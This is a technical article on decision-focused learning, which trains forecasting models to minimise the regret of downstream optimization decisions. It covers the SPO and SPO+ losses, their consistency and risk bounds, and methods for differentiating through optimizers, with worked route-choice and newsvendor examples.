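# Decision-focused learning: training forecasts for the decisions they lead to

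## From forecasts to decisions, and why accuracy can mislead

Decision-focused learning trains a forecasting model to reduce the cost of the decisions its forecasts lead to, whereas ordinary training brings the forecasts as close as possible to what later happened. Its premise is that the more accurate of two forecasts can lead to the worse decision. The method belongs mainly to operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning problems such as routing vehicles, stocking shops and scheduling power stations, though machine learning researchers have worked on versions of it since the 1990s.

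### The two-stage pipeline

A delivery company has to choose a route before it knows how long each road will take today, but it does know the weather, the hour, the day of the week and the length of every road. The usual approach is called the two-stage pipeline, or predict-then-optimize. First, the company fits a statistical model to past journeys and uses it to forecast travel times from the known facts. Then a routing program treats those forecasts as the true times and returns the quickest route.

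Some notation makes it exact. The *features* $x$ are the facts known in advance. The vector $c$ holds the costs that nobody knows until afterwards, one entry per road. The model $h$ produces a forecast $\hat c = h(x)$. The *feasible set* $S$ contains every decision open to the planner, here every unbroken path from the depot to the customer. A decision $w$ is a list with a 1 for each road on the route and a 0 for each road off it, so its total cost is the sum $c^\top w$. The *optimizer*, or solver, is the program that returns the cheapest feasible decision for whatever costs it receives:

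$$w^*(\hat c) \in \arg\min_{w \in S} \hat c^\top w .$$

The notation follows Liu (2026), *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial for operations researchers. The same formula covers matching workers to jobs, picking the best $k$ items from a list, and sending goods through a network.

The standard choice in the first stage is least squares, which picks the model that minimizes the average of $\|h(x_i) - c_i\|^2$ over past cases. This calculation does not use $S$, so an error on a road that no sensible route would use counts as much as an equal error on the road that determines which route is best.

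### Regret

*Regret* is the true cost of the decision taken on the forecast, minus the cost of the best decision in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c).$$

It is never negative, and it is zero whenever the forecast leads to a decision as good as the best one. Some authors call it the decision loss. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) named it the SPO loss, after the title of their paper, *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*.

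Suppose a driver must choose between two routes. Route A takes 10 minutes, which the driver knows. Route B takes 9 minutes, but the driver has only a forecast of that time. If the forecast for B is 10.5, its squared error is $1.5^2 = 2.25$. The optimizer picks A, so the trip takes 10 minutes when 9 was possible, and the regret is 1. If the forecast for B is 2, its squared error is $7^2 = 49$, but the optimizer picks B and the regret is 0. The second forecast leads to the better decision even though its squared error is about twenty times larger. The regret is 0 for any forecast below 10 and 1 for any forecast above 10.

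Whether a forecast error leads to a worse decision can depend on its direction as well as its size. *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), illustrates this with a choice between two items worth 2.5 and 3, of which the planner may take only one. Forecasting their values as 1.5 and 3 gives a squared error of 1 and the right choice. Forecasting 2.5 and 2 gives the same squared error but the wrong choice, which loses 0.5. Forecasting 1.5 and 4 doubles the squared error but still gives the right choice, because underrating the worse item and overrating the better one both move the forecast further from the point where the choice would change.

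Accuracy still matters. A perfect forecast has zero regret, and Liu shows that an imperfect forecast's regret is at most the size of its error times the width of the feasible set, so regret approaches zero as the error does. In the driver's case, a forecast for B that is off by less than 1 never causes a mistake. But real models have errors well above zero, and Mandi and colleagues point out that reducing the error further may then leave regret unchanged or even raise it.

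### When the average is enough

The driver's example treats B's travel time as fixed, but in practice the same features can precede different outcomes. Suppose B takes 5 on four days out of five and 25 on the fifth, when a level crossing closes, and the features give no warning. A driver who has to commit beforehand should still take B, since its average of 9 is lower than a certain 10.

The average settles the matter because the cost of a route is *linear* in $c$: it is a sum of road costs, each multiplied by a 0 or a 1. The expected value of such a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

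$$\mathbb{E}[c^\top w \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[c \mid x]^\top w .$$

The right-hand side contains only the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[c \mid x]$, the average cost given the features. The spread of the costs and the worst case do not matter here, though they would for a driver who must not be late, because that driver would have a different objective. As long as the objective is linear in the unknown costs and the feasible set is known, the optimizer needs only the conditional mean from the forecaster.

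Even that ideal forecast leaves some regret, because regret is measured against a driver who knew about the level crossing. Taking B every day costs 15 too much on one day in five, an average regret of 3. Taking A every day costs 5 too much on the other four, an average regret of 4. The difference, 1, is also the regret calculated from the average costs, 10 and 9. Liu states the general identity that a forecast's expected regret exceeds that of the conditional mean by exactly the forecast's regret when the conditional mean is taken as the true cost.

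The newsvendor problem, a classic of inventory theory, shows what happens without linearity. A shop orders stock before it knows the demand $D$. Each unit costs $a$ to buy, unsold units are worthless, and each customer who leaves empty-handed costs the shop $p$, with $p$ greater than $a$. If the shop orders $w$ units, its expected cost is

$$a\,w + p\,\mathbb{E}[(D - w)^+],$$

where $(D-w)^+$ is the unmet demand, or zero if there is none. One more unit costs $a$ for certain and saves $p$ only if demand turns out to exceed $w$. The shop should therefore go on adding units until the probability of running out has fallen to $a/p$. With $F$ for the cumulative distribution of demand, the best order is

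$$w^* = F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p-a}{p}\right),$$

which is a quantile of demand and in general not its mean. Say a unit costs 2, a lost customer costs 10, and demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The mean is 50. The formula points to the 80th percentile, which is 80. Ordering 50 costs 225 on average and ordering 80 costs 180. A shop that forecasts mean demand flawlessly, and then orders that amount, pays a quarter more than it needs to.

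So the best single number to give an optimizer depends on the decision, and for the newsvendor it is not what most people would call expected demand. Sometimes no point forecast of demand leads to the best order, and the planner needs the whole distribution. Liu reports examples of this from shops that stock several items. Uncertain constraints cause a similar problem, because a plan that is feasible in the average case may be impossible on many actual days.

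### Models that cannot match the truth

In the linear case, the optimal decision depends on the forecast distribution only through the conditional mean, which least squares is meant to estimate. Why, then, would anyone train on regret?

The answer depends on whether the model family contains the true relation between features and outcomes. A family that does is *well-specified*, and one that does not is *misspecified*. For example, straight lines are well-specified for a straight trend but misspecified for a curve. When the family is well-specified and data are plentiful, least squares finds the conditional mean, which leads to good decisions without training for them directly. A misspecified model must be wrong for some inputs, and the training loss determines which ones.

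Elmachtoub and Grigas built a small example with 20 data points, a single feature $x$ running from 0 to 2, and two roads whose costs follow curves. The model must predict each road's cost with a straight line, and the optimizer switches roads where the lines cross. The least-squares lines follow the data closely, but they cross far from where the true costs do, so the model picks the wrong road for every $x$ in between. The lines that minimize regret fit the data poorly but cross in the right place, so the model picks the right road for all 20 points. Many other pairs of lines do equally well, since they only need to cross between 0.8 and 0.9. Elmachtoub and Grigas remark that mixing some least-squares loss into the training would make the lines look less odd.

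Predictive honesty means that a model's output is its best estimate of the quantity the output is named after, regardless of the decision that follows. Lines like these lead to good choices of road but misstate the roads' costs, so it is unclear whether a model trained on regret still predicts or has become a decision rule whose outputs only look like predictions.

### Where the idea came from

An early and clear version of this argument comes from finance. In *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1997, Bengio (1998) considered a neural network that feeds a trading rule and argued for training the two together. When the network is trained alone on squared error until no small change to its parameters reduces that error, some small change to them would generally still raise profit, because the two criteria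 rarely reach their best values at the same point.

Bengio tested this on 35 Canadian stocks with monthly data from 1984 to 1995. He had noticed that as the network's squared error fell during training, its profits sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Over a six-year test period, buying and holding all the stocks returned 6.8% a year. The network he trained on squared error returned 9.7%, and the one he trained on trading profit after transaction costs returned 14.2%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the forecaster's training, because the profit-trained system also learned the nine parameters of its trading rule. Bengio calls the network a "prediction" module but calls the number it gives the trading rule for each stock a "desirability" value.

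Operations researchers reached the same idea by studying inventory problems. In *A practical inventory control policy using operational statistics*, Liyanage and Shanthikumar (2005) studied the newsvendor problem when the distribution of demand is unknown. They showed that estimating the distribution's parameters first and then maximizing expected profit gives a suboptimal order, and they proposed combining the two steps.

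Kao, Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Directed Regression*, worked out how far the case for decision training depends on misspecification. They studied linear regression for decisions with quadratic costs and no constraints, and compared least squares with coefficients that minimize the decision cost on the training data. In their model of the problem, where the regression lacks some relevant features, the best coefficients are a weighted average of the two, and the weight on the decision-trained ones is

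$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_w^2 / (N \sigma_\varepsilon^2)} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of training cases, $\sigma_w$ the noise in the outcomes, and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ the typical strength of the missing features. If no features are missing, $\lambda$ is 0 and least squares is optimal. As the missing features grow in importance, or $N$ increases, $\lambda$ moves towards 1. Their simulations on synthetic data are consistent with this. With 20 training cases and 55 of the 60 relevant features, the blend had an excess loss about 20% below that of either pure method. With all 60 features, plain least squares did as well as the blend.

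Two groups working at the same time gave the idea its current form in 2017. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, trained neural networks by passing gradients back through the optimizer. They credited Bengio as a philosophical predecessor and complained that nearly everyone who followed him had stayed within finance. In their best-known test, a grid operator schedules electricity generation for the next 24 hours, and a shortage costs a hundred times as much per unit as a surplus. The network they trained for accuracy had the lower forecast error, but the decision-trained network had a 38.6% lower cost. The decision-trained network's cost was also 8.6% below that of a cruder method that kept squared error but gave more weight to the costly training cases. The cruder method's results varied a great deal from run to run. In a second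 test, on battery trading, the gains were not statistically significant.

The other group, Elmachtoub and Grigas, studied problems with linear objectives, where regret changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. They proposed a substitute, SPO+, that has no such jumps and can be minimized efficiently.

The field has kept several names from these separate beginnings. Besides decision-focused learning, Liu lists task-based, decision-aware and end-to-end learning, predict+optimize, smart predict-then-optimize, and the older "operational statistics". "End-to-end" is the most likely to confuse readers, because machine learning researchers also use it for systems that go straight from raw input to final output with no forecast in between. "Predict-then-optimize" is ambiguous too. Many papers use it for the two-stage pipeline, while Mandi and colleagues use it for the underlying problem, however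 the model is trained, and call the two-stage approach "prediction-focused learning".

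## The SPO loss and its convex substitute SPO+

Because regret changes only in jumps, Elmachtoub and Grigas train on SPO+, which is never smaller than regret. They derive it from a version of regret that specifies how to handle ties between decisions.

### Ties and the zero forecast

Regret, as defined so far, depends on how the optimizer breaks ties. If the driver's forecast is 10 minutes for both routes, the optimizer may return either, so the regret can be 0 or 1. Let $z^*(c)$ be the lowest cost of any feasible decision under the costs $c$, and let $W^*(\hat c)$ be the set of decisions that are best under the forecast $\hat c$.

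Suppose the loss counted only the cheapest of the tied decisions. A model could then score perfectly by forecasting zero for every road on every day. All routes would cost nothing under that forecast, so all would tie for best, and the truly best route would always be among them. To close this loophole, Elmachtoub and Grigas count the most expensive of the tied decisions instead:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w \in W^*(\hat c)} c^\top w - z^*(c).$$

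This is the SPO loss, which equals regret when the forecast has a single best decision. A forecast of zero for everything now gets the same loss as choosing the worst route in the network.

The rule can make a correct forecast score worse than a wrong one when all decisions are equally good on average. In an example from Elmachtoub and Grigas, a single cost is normally distributed around 0 and the decision $w$ can be anywhere between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. The correct forecast of the mean, 0, has twice the expected loss of a forecast of 1, because it leaves every $w$ tied and the loss then counts whichever turns out worst. They regard such cases as degenerate, since a real-valued forecast almost never produces an exact tie.

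### Cones of cost vectors

The SPO loss has a simple geometry when the feasible set is a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Some corner is always optimal, so each corner is the best decision for its own region of cost vectors. Liu describes these regions as cones, meaning that if a cost vector belongs to one, so does every positive multiple of it. The driver's cost vectors are points in a plane, with A's time on one axis and B's on the other. The diagonal where the two times are equal divides the plane into two cones, one for each route.

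The loss is flat within each cone because the decision does not change there. It can jump at the border between cones, where the decision switches. The loss also does not depend on the scale of the forecast, because multiplying every forecast cost by the same positive number leaves the best decision unchanged. For example, forecasts of (1000, 200) and (10, 2) for the two routes both have zero regret.

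Training a forecaster on regret is therefore close to classification, because the forecast affects regret only through the cone it falls in. Liu measures how secure a decision is by the distance from the forecast to the nearest border. That distance is about 0.35 for (10, 10.5), so a small change in the forecast could reverse the decision, and about 5.7 for (10, 2). Liu also proves that moving a forecast away from the true costs along a straight line never lowers its regret. In the examples where a larger error gave a better decision, the errors were in different directions.

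The scale of a forecast can affect how far one can trust the resulting decision. When the feasible set has a rounded boundary, the same small error turns a short cost vector through a larger angle than a long one, which moves the decision further. For such sets, *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (2019) proposes a version of the SPO loss with an extra penalty for forecasts close to zero.

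The flatness is what defeats ordinary training. Gradient descent, the usual way of fitting a neural network, computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter $\theta$ and moves the parameters a little way downhill. By the chain rule, the slope of the regret is

$$c^\top \, \frac{\partial w^*(\hat c)}{\partial \hat c} \, \frac{\partial \hat c}{\partial \theta}.$$

The middle factor is the change in the decision per unit change in the forecast. It is zero inside every cone and undefined on the borders. At (10, 10.5) the driver's regret is 1, and it is still 1 at (10, 10.4), so the slope doesn't show that lowering the forecast for B would help. Liu shows that averaging over the randomness in the costs leaves the slope at zero inside the cones, because the decision depends only on the forecast and still changes only at the borders.

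### Deriving SPO+

Elmachtoub and Grigas derive SPO+ from the SPO loss in three steps, each replacing the previous quantity with one at least as large. The final quantity is *convex* in the forecast. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so it has no false minima where a training method could get stuck.

They begin with duality, a standard technique for moving a constraint into the objective at a price. The awkward constraint is that $w$ must be one of the best decisions under the forecast. Lift it, so that $w$ may be any feasible decision, but charge a price $\alpha$ for every unit by which the forecast cost of $w$ exceeds the forecast optimum:

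$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c, c) \;\le\; \max_{w \in S} \left\{ c^\top w - \alpha\left(\hat c^\top w - z^*(\hat c)\right) \right\} - z^*(c).$$

The decisions that are best under the forecast incur no penalty, and the maximum now covers more decisions than before, so the right-hand side cannot be smaller than the SPO loss. It falls as $\alpha$ rises. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that it equals the SPO loss in the limit, and at some finite $\alpha$ when the feasible region is a polyhedron, so the derivation is still exact at this point.

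The value of $\alpha$ that makes the bound exact differs between training cases, but SPO+ uses 2 for all of them. Multiplying $\alpha$ by a number has the same effect as multiplying the forecasts by it, so the choice mostly sets the scale of the forecasts. Under conditions given below, the ideal forecast is the average cost when $\alpha = 2$ and half the average cost when $\alpha = 4$. The drawback of fixing $\alpha$ is that a forecast favouring the right decision by only a small margin now has a positive loss.

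What still prevents convexity is the term $2z^*(\hat c)$. It is the minimum of many linear functions of $\hat c$, which makes it concave, like an upturned bowl. But the truly best decision $w^*(c)$ is feasible, so its forecast cost is at least the forecast optimum: $z^*(\hat c) \le \hat c^\top w^*(c)$. The right-hand side is a straight-line approximation to $z^*$, taken at the true costs, and it is exact whenever the forecast leads to the right decision. Substituting it gives

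$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w \in S} (c - 2\hat c)^\top w + 2\hat c^\top w^*(c) - z^*(c).$$

The driver's true costs are (10, 9), so the best decision is B. If the forecast is (10, 10.5), then $c - 2\hat c$ is $(-10, -12)$ and the maximum over the two routes is $-10$. The next term is twice the forecast for B, or 21, and the last is B's true cost, 9. So SPO+ is $-10 + 21 - 9 = 2$. If the forecast is (10, 2), then $c - 2\hat c$ is $(-10, 5)$, and SPO+ is $5 + 4 - 9 = 0$. The table also includes a forecast that favours B only slightly.

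| Forecast (A, B) | Regret | Bound with price 2 | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10.5) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (10, 9.8) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (10, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fixing the multiplier at 2 causes the excess in the middle row, and the straight-line approximation causes the excess in the top row. If $g$ is the forecast time for A minus the forecast time for B, in minutes, SPO+ in this problem is $\max\{0,\, 1 - 2g\}$. It reaches zero once the forecast favours B by half a minute, which is half the true difference.

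*Risk Guarantees for End-to-End Prediction and Optimization Processes* (Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan, 2020) rearranges the formula to make it easier to read. SPO+ is the regret the truly best decision would have if the costs were $2\hat c - c$. Since $2\hat c - c = c + 2(\hat c - c)$, these are the true costs plus twice the forecast error. SPO+ is therefore zero when the truly best decision would still be best if the error were doubled. For the forecast (10, 9.8), the error on B is 0.8. Doubling it raises B's cost to 10.6, above A's cost of 10, so the loss is 0.6.

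The doubled error also penalizes a forecast of zero. When $\hat c = 0$, the imagined costs are $-c$, and SPO+ equals the full gap between the worst decision and the best. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) discusses a contrastive loss that has the same form as SPO+ but uses $\hat c$ in place of $2\hat c - c$, and a model can bring that loss to zero by forecasting zero everywhere. The paper also proves that, when the best decision is unique, forecasts trained on SPO+ withstand larger disturbances before the decision changes. The half-minute margin in the driver's problem is an example.

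### One training step, and the algorithm

SPO+ has kinks, so it does not have a slope everywhere, but it always has a *subgradient*, which plays the same part in training. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that one subgradient is

$$2\left(w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat c - c)\right),$$

twice the difference between the truly best decision and the best decision under the doubled error. Computing it takes two calls to the optimizer and no differentiation of the optimizer at all.

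At the forecast (10, 10.5), the vector $2\hat c - c$ is (10, 12), so the optimizer returns A, or (1, 0). The best decision under the true costs is B, or (0, 1). The subgradient is therefore $(-2, 2)$. Training moves in the opposite direction, raising the forecast for A and lowering that for B. With a step size of 0.1, the forecast becomes (10.2, 10.3) and SPO+ falls from 2 to 1.2. Regret is still 1 because A still has the lower forecast. A second step gives (10.4, 10.1). B now has the lower forecast, so regret drops to 0, while SPO+ is 0.4. A third step gives (10.6, 9.9), where SPO+ is zero and the updates stop.

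The forecast for A started exactly right and ended 0.6 too high. This happens because the update depends on how the two routes compare, and raising the forecast for A changes that comparison as much as lowering the forecast for B. In a larger network, a step changes only the forecasts for roads on exactly one of the two routes. Roads on both routes or on neither get no correction, however wrong their forecasts are.

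In practice a step adjusts the parameters of a model rather than the forecast itself. Elmachtoub and Grigas work with linear models, $\hat c = Bx$, where $B$ is a matrix of coefficients, and they add a penalty $\lambda\,\Omega(B)$ that discourages large coefficients. Their stochastic gradient algorithm starts from $B = 0$ and repeats the following:

1. Draw a small batch of past cases at random. They recommend 5 or 10.
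2. For each case $i$, compute the forecast $Bx_i$ and solve the decision problem with costs $2Bx_i - c_i$.
3. Subtract that solution from the best decision in hindsight, $w^*(c_i)$, and multiply the difference by the features $x_i$ to find the change each coefficient needs.
4. Average over the batch, add the slope of the penalty, and move $B$ a short way in the opposite direction, with steps that shrink over time.

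The final model is a weighted average of the matrices from all iterations. The printed algorithm omits the factor of 2 in the subgradient. This only changes the effective step size if there is no penalty, but it doubles the penalty's weight if there is one. Elmachtoub and Grigas also suggest holding out some data, measuring true regret on it during training, and choosing the model with the lowest regret.

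The expense lies in the second step, since every case in every batch needs a fresh solution. For that price the method works with any optimizer, including one for integer problems, and it tolerates approximate solutions if the user is content with results of about the same accuracy. When the constraints are a known list of linear inequalities, $S = \{w : Aw \ge b\}$, there is an alternative that involves no sampling. Duality turns the maximum inside SPO+ into a minimum over new variables $p_i$, one vector for each training case, and the whole training problem becomes

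$$\min_{B,\,p} \; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \left[ -b^\top p_i + 2\,(Bx_i)^\top w^*(c_i) - z^*(c_i) \right] + \lambda\,\Omega(B)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad A^\top p_i = 2Bx_i - c_i, \quad p_i \ge 0 .$$

With a penalty on the absolute sizes of the coefficients, the training problem is a single linear program that commercial software can solve to high accuracy. The program grows with the number of cases, so Elmachtoub and Grigas expect the stochastic method to work better on large data sets.

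### Classification as a special case

SPO+ generalizes the hinge loss, which has been used in machine learning for decades. To see the link to classification, let the cost $c$ be a label, either $+1$ or $-1$, and let the decision be a number between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. A positive forecast leads to the decision $-\tfrac12$, which is the best one if the label is $+1$ and the worst if it is $-1$. The SPO loss is then 0 when the forecast has the same sign as the label and 1 when it does not. This is the *0-1 loss*, which counts a classifier's mistakes. Finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in many settings, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Elmachtoub and Grigas conclude that minimizing the SPO loss is at least as hard in general.

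Classification researchers avoid the problem by minimizing the hinge loss, $\max\{0,\, 1 - c\hat c\}$, the basis of the support vector machine. It is convex, never below the 0-1 loss, and zero only when the forecast has the right sign by a sufficient margin. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan calculate that SPO+ in this setting is $\max\{0,\, 1 - 2c\hat c\}$, the hinge loss of a forecast twice as large. Elmachtoub and Grigas omit the 2 because their proof uses a price of 1 at that point, but the two results differ only in scale. The driver's loss, $\max\{0,\, 1 - 2g\}$, has the same form.

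### When minimizing SPO+ minimizes regret

A substitute loss is useful only if forecasts that do well on it also do well on the original loss. The usual minimum requirement is *Fisher consistency*, meaning that the forecasts that minimize the expected substitute loss also minimize expected regret when the full data distribution is known and the model is unrestricted.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove this for SPO+ when, given the features,

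- the costs have a continuous distribution with positive density everywhere;
- the distribution is symmetric about its mean $\bar c$, so that a deviation in one direction is as likely as the opposite deviation;
- one decision is uniquely best under $\bar c$; and
- the feasible set contains more than one decision.

Normally distributed noise meets the conditions on the distribution. The key to the proof is that expected SPO+ is at its minimum when

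$$\mathbb{E}[w^*(c)] = \mathbb{E}[w^*(2\hat c - c)].$$

If the distribution is symmetric and the forecast is $\bar c$, then $2\bar c - c$ is the reflection of $c$ through the mean and has the same distribution, so the two sides are equal. If the density is also positive everywhere, there is no other solution.

Under the theorem's conditions, expected SPO+ has a single minimum, at $\bar c$, whereas regret is the same for every forecast inside the same cone as $\bar c$. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model trained on SPO+ therefore learns the same forecast as one trained with least squares, which is the conditional mean of the costs.

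Without symmetry the result can fail in an ordinary setting. Change the level crossing so that B takes 5 minutes on four days out of five and 40 on the fifth, while A always takes 10. B now averages 12 minutes, so A is the better choice. In terms of $g$, the minutes by which the forecast puts A above B, expected SPO+ is

$$0.8 \max\{0,\, 5 - 2g\} + 0.2 \max\{0,\, 30 + 2g\},$$

and its minimum is at $g = 2.5$. The SPO+ forecast favours B by two and a half minutes, and a driver who follows it loses two minutes a day on average. Least squares would forecast 12 for B and send the driver along A. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan prove the general version for problems with a single uncertain cost: the sign of the SPO+ forecast matches the sign of the median, while the best decision depends on the sign of the mean. On most days B is faster, and a rare long delay does not move the median. Travel times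 with occasional long delays are skewed in just this way.

In one of Elmachtoub and Grigas's examples, the costs are continuous but asymmetric, the average cost vector is (2, 2), and the unique minimum of expected SPO+ is a forecast of (0, 0), which leaves all decisions tied. In another, the costs are symmetric but take only two values. Expected SPO+ then has several minima, one of which leads to the wrong decision. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan add that SPO+ is not consistent for classification with more than two classes, where it also performed poorly in their simulations. Squared error is consistent for any distribution with finite variance.

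### How much data the guarantee needs

Fisher consistency concerns the exact minimum of expected SPO+, which training on finite data does not reach. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, study how close expected SPO+ must be to its minimum to guarantee that expected regret is within $\varepsilon$ of its own minimum. The calibration function gives this distance for each $\varepsilon$, and a surrogate loss is calibrated if the function is positive for every $\varepsilon > 0$. This is unrelated to forecast calibration, which compares forecasts with average outcomes.

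The conditions of the consistency theorem are too weak to give a bound on excess regret in terms of excess SPO+ that holds uniformly across distributions. Liu and Grigas construct a continuous, symmetric distribution with two narrow peaks and a forecast whose expected regret is $\varepsilon$ above the minimum. As the peaks narrow, the forecast's excess SPO+ shrinks to zero, but its excess regret stays at $\varepsilon$. They exclude such cases by requiring the density to be at least a fixed fraction of a normal density centred on the mean.

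With that requirement, for a polyhedron, bringing SPO+ within a constant times $\varepsilon^2$ of its minimum is enough to bring regret within a small $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. If the model family also contains the true conditional mean, the excess regret of a model trained on $n$ cases shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes sixteen times the data. For feasible sets with a smoothly rounded boundary, such as portfolios that must meet a minimum level of diversification, the rate improves to $n^{-1/2}$ and halving the bound takes four times the data. With these sets, the optimal decision changes gradually with the forecast instead of jumping between corners. This case requires a different condition on the noise, a form of rotational symmetry. *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method with Dependent Data* (2024) extends both kinds of result to time series, in which successive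 observations depend on each other.

These are rates, and the constants in front of them are another matter. The constant in the polyhedral bound contains the factor

$$\left(1 + \frac{2\sqrt3\, D_S}{d_S}\right)^{1-d},$$

where $D_S$ is the diameter of the feasible set, $d_S$ its width in the narrowest direction, and $d$ the number of uncertain costs. The diameter is never less than the width, so with 20 uncertain costs the factor is below one in a trillion whatever the shape of the set. In a routing problem the rule that every road must connect to the next leaves the set flat in some directions. Its width there is zero, and the bound is empty unless someone first rewrites the problem in fewer dimensions.

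Least squares does rather well in the comparison. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan prove, without a symmetry condition, that its excess regret is at most $D_S$ times the square root of its excess squared error. Liu and Grigas cite a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for least squares on polyhedra, from Hu and colleagues, and leave open whether SPO+ can match that rate.

All of these guarantees for SPO+ assume a model that can represent the true conditional mean, so the consistency theorem does not apply to misspecified models, the case that motivates decision training. Elmachtoub and Grigas acknowledge this and rely on experiments to support SPO+. Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, observe that the approximation error of earlier substitutes does not vanish as the data grow. They propose a different family of losses whose error does vanish, so training on them eventually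 leads to the best decisions the model family allows, even when it is misspecified. They describe this as the first such result.

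## Other ways to train through an optimizer

SPO+ works only when the objective is linear in the unknown costs and the training data include the true costs. Many other methods use the chain rule and estimate the factor that makes ordinary training fail, which is how much the decision changes per unit change in the forecast. Others replace regret with a loss that is easier to train on. These methods differ in what they assume about the problem and in how often they call the optimizer, which usually accounts for most of the training time.

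### Differentiating the optimality conditions

In some problems the decision moves gradually with the forecast, so its slope exists and one can calculate it. Suppose a haulier divides one load between routes A and B, and each route gets slower as more goods travel on it. The haulier chooses the shares $w_A$ and $w_B$ to minimize

$$w_A^2 + w_B^2 + \hat c_A w_A + \hat c_B w_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_A + w_B = 1,\; w \ge 0 .$$

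The best shares satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that attach a price to each constraint. The price is zero unless the constraint binds, meaning that it holds with equality. With both shares positive and $\nu$ as the price on the rule that they add up to 1, the conditions are

$$2w_A + \hat c_A + \nu = 0, \qquad 2w_B + \hat c_B + \nu = 0, \qquad w_A + w_B = 1 .$$

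If the forecast for B rises by a small amount $\delta$, the three equations must still hold, so the changes satisfy $2\,dw_A + d\nu = 0$, $2\,dw_B + \delta + d\nu = 0$ and $dw_A + dw_B = 0$. The solution is $dw_A = \delta/4$ and $dw_B = -\delta/4$.

Suppose the forecast costs for A and B are (10, 10.5) and the true costs are (10, 9). The haulier sends 0.375 of the load along B, when the best share is 0.75, and the regret is 0.28. At the chosen split, moving load from A to B would cut the true cost at a rate of 1.5 per unit. Multiplying by the slopes gives a regret gradient of $-0.375$ for A's forecast and $+0.375$ for B's, so training raises the forecast for A and lowers the one for B.

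Amos and Kolter's OptNet (2017) differentiates through any convex quadratic program by solving the problem and then solving the linear system that comes from differentiating its optimality conditions. Donti and colleagues trained their electricity scheduler this way. A later tool, cvxpylayers, extends the approach to most convex problems by first rewriting them in a standard form. In these tools, the optimizer becomes one layer of a neural network, so researchers call them differentiable optimization layers, and any loss can follow the layer.

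The gradient is zero when the constraints keep small changes in the forecast from changing the decision. If the forecast for B is 13, the whole load goes along A, and it still would if the forecast were slightly lower, so the gradient is zero even though the regret is 1.125.

In linear problems, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. In 2019, Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe proposed adding a small quadratic term, $\mu\|w\|^2$, to the objective during training and removing it afterwards. If the decisions must be whole numbers, training also allows fractions. With $\mu = 1$, this turns the driver's choice of route into the haulier's problem. The load is split only when the two forecasts are within $2\mu$ minutes of each other. With $\mu = 0.1$ that limit is 0.2 minutes, so at (10, 10.5) the gradient is zero again.

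In a 2025 paper on surrogate losses, Mandi and colleagues show that the problem is general. They simulated choosing the most valuable of 5 to 100 items. The gradient of regret was zero whenever $\mu$ was below 1. Above 1 a gradient appeared, but the smoothed decisions had moved away from the original problem's. They recommend keeping the layer but training on SPO+ or a contrastive loss instead of regret. The gradients of these losses contain a difference between two decisions, which remains even when the slope of the decision is zero. In tests on routing, knapsack and facility-location problems, this led to lower regret than minimizing regret through the same layer.

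### Adding noise to the forecast

Another approach, which Berthet and colleagues published in 2020, leaves the optimizer alone and blurs its input. Add random noise to the forecast, solve the problem, repeat with fresh noise, and average the decisions. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each of the driver's forecasts, the optimizer picks B in about 24% of draws at (10, 10.5) and in about 29% at (10, 10.4). The average decision therefore responds to a change that left the original decision untouched. With $M$ draws of standard normal noise $\eta_m$, scaled by $\varepsilon$, the estimated slope is

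$$\frac{\partial \bar w}{\partial \hat c} \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} w^*(\hat c + \varepsilon \eta_m)\, \eta_m^\top .$$

The method works with any optimizer because it uses only the decisions the optimizer returns. Choosing $\varepsilon$ is difficult because a small value makes the estimate erratic, while a large one averages over decisions that have little to do with the forecast. Adding noise can also make a travel time negative, which some routing algorithms cannot handle, so a later variant multiplies travel times by positive noise instead.

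The *Fenchel–Young loss* built on the same noise has a simpler gradient, the best decision in hindsight minus the average noisy decision:

$$w^*(c) - \bar w(\hat c).$$

At (10, 10.5) this is $(0, 1) - (0.76, 0.24) = (-0.76, 0.76)$. The formula uses the best past decisions but not the costs that made them best, so one can train on records of an expert's decisions. Training with it also keeps widening the gap between the forecasts after the choice of route is right, in smaller steps as the gap grows.

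Pogančić and colleagues replaced the noise with a deliberate push. Their black-box interpolation solves the problem at the forecast and again after adding a multiple $\delta$ of the loss's slope with respect to the decision. For regret that slope is the true cost vector, so the gradient is

$$\frac{w^*(\hat c + \delta c) - w^*(\hat c)}{\delta}.$$

For the driver, with $\delta = 1$, the second call uses (20, 19.5) and returns B, so the gradient is $(-1, 1)$. With $\delta = 0.1$, it uses (11, 11.4) and still returns A, so the gradient is zero. $\delta$ has to be large enough to change the decision, and the required size isn't known in advance. Once the forecast favours B by any margin, the gradient is zero for every $\delta$.

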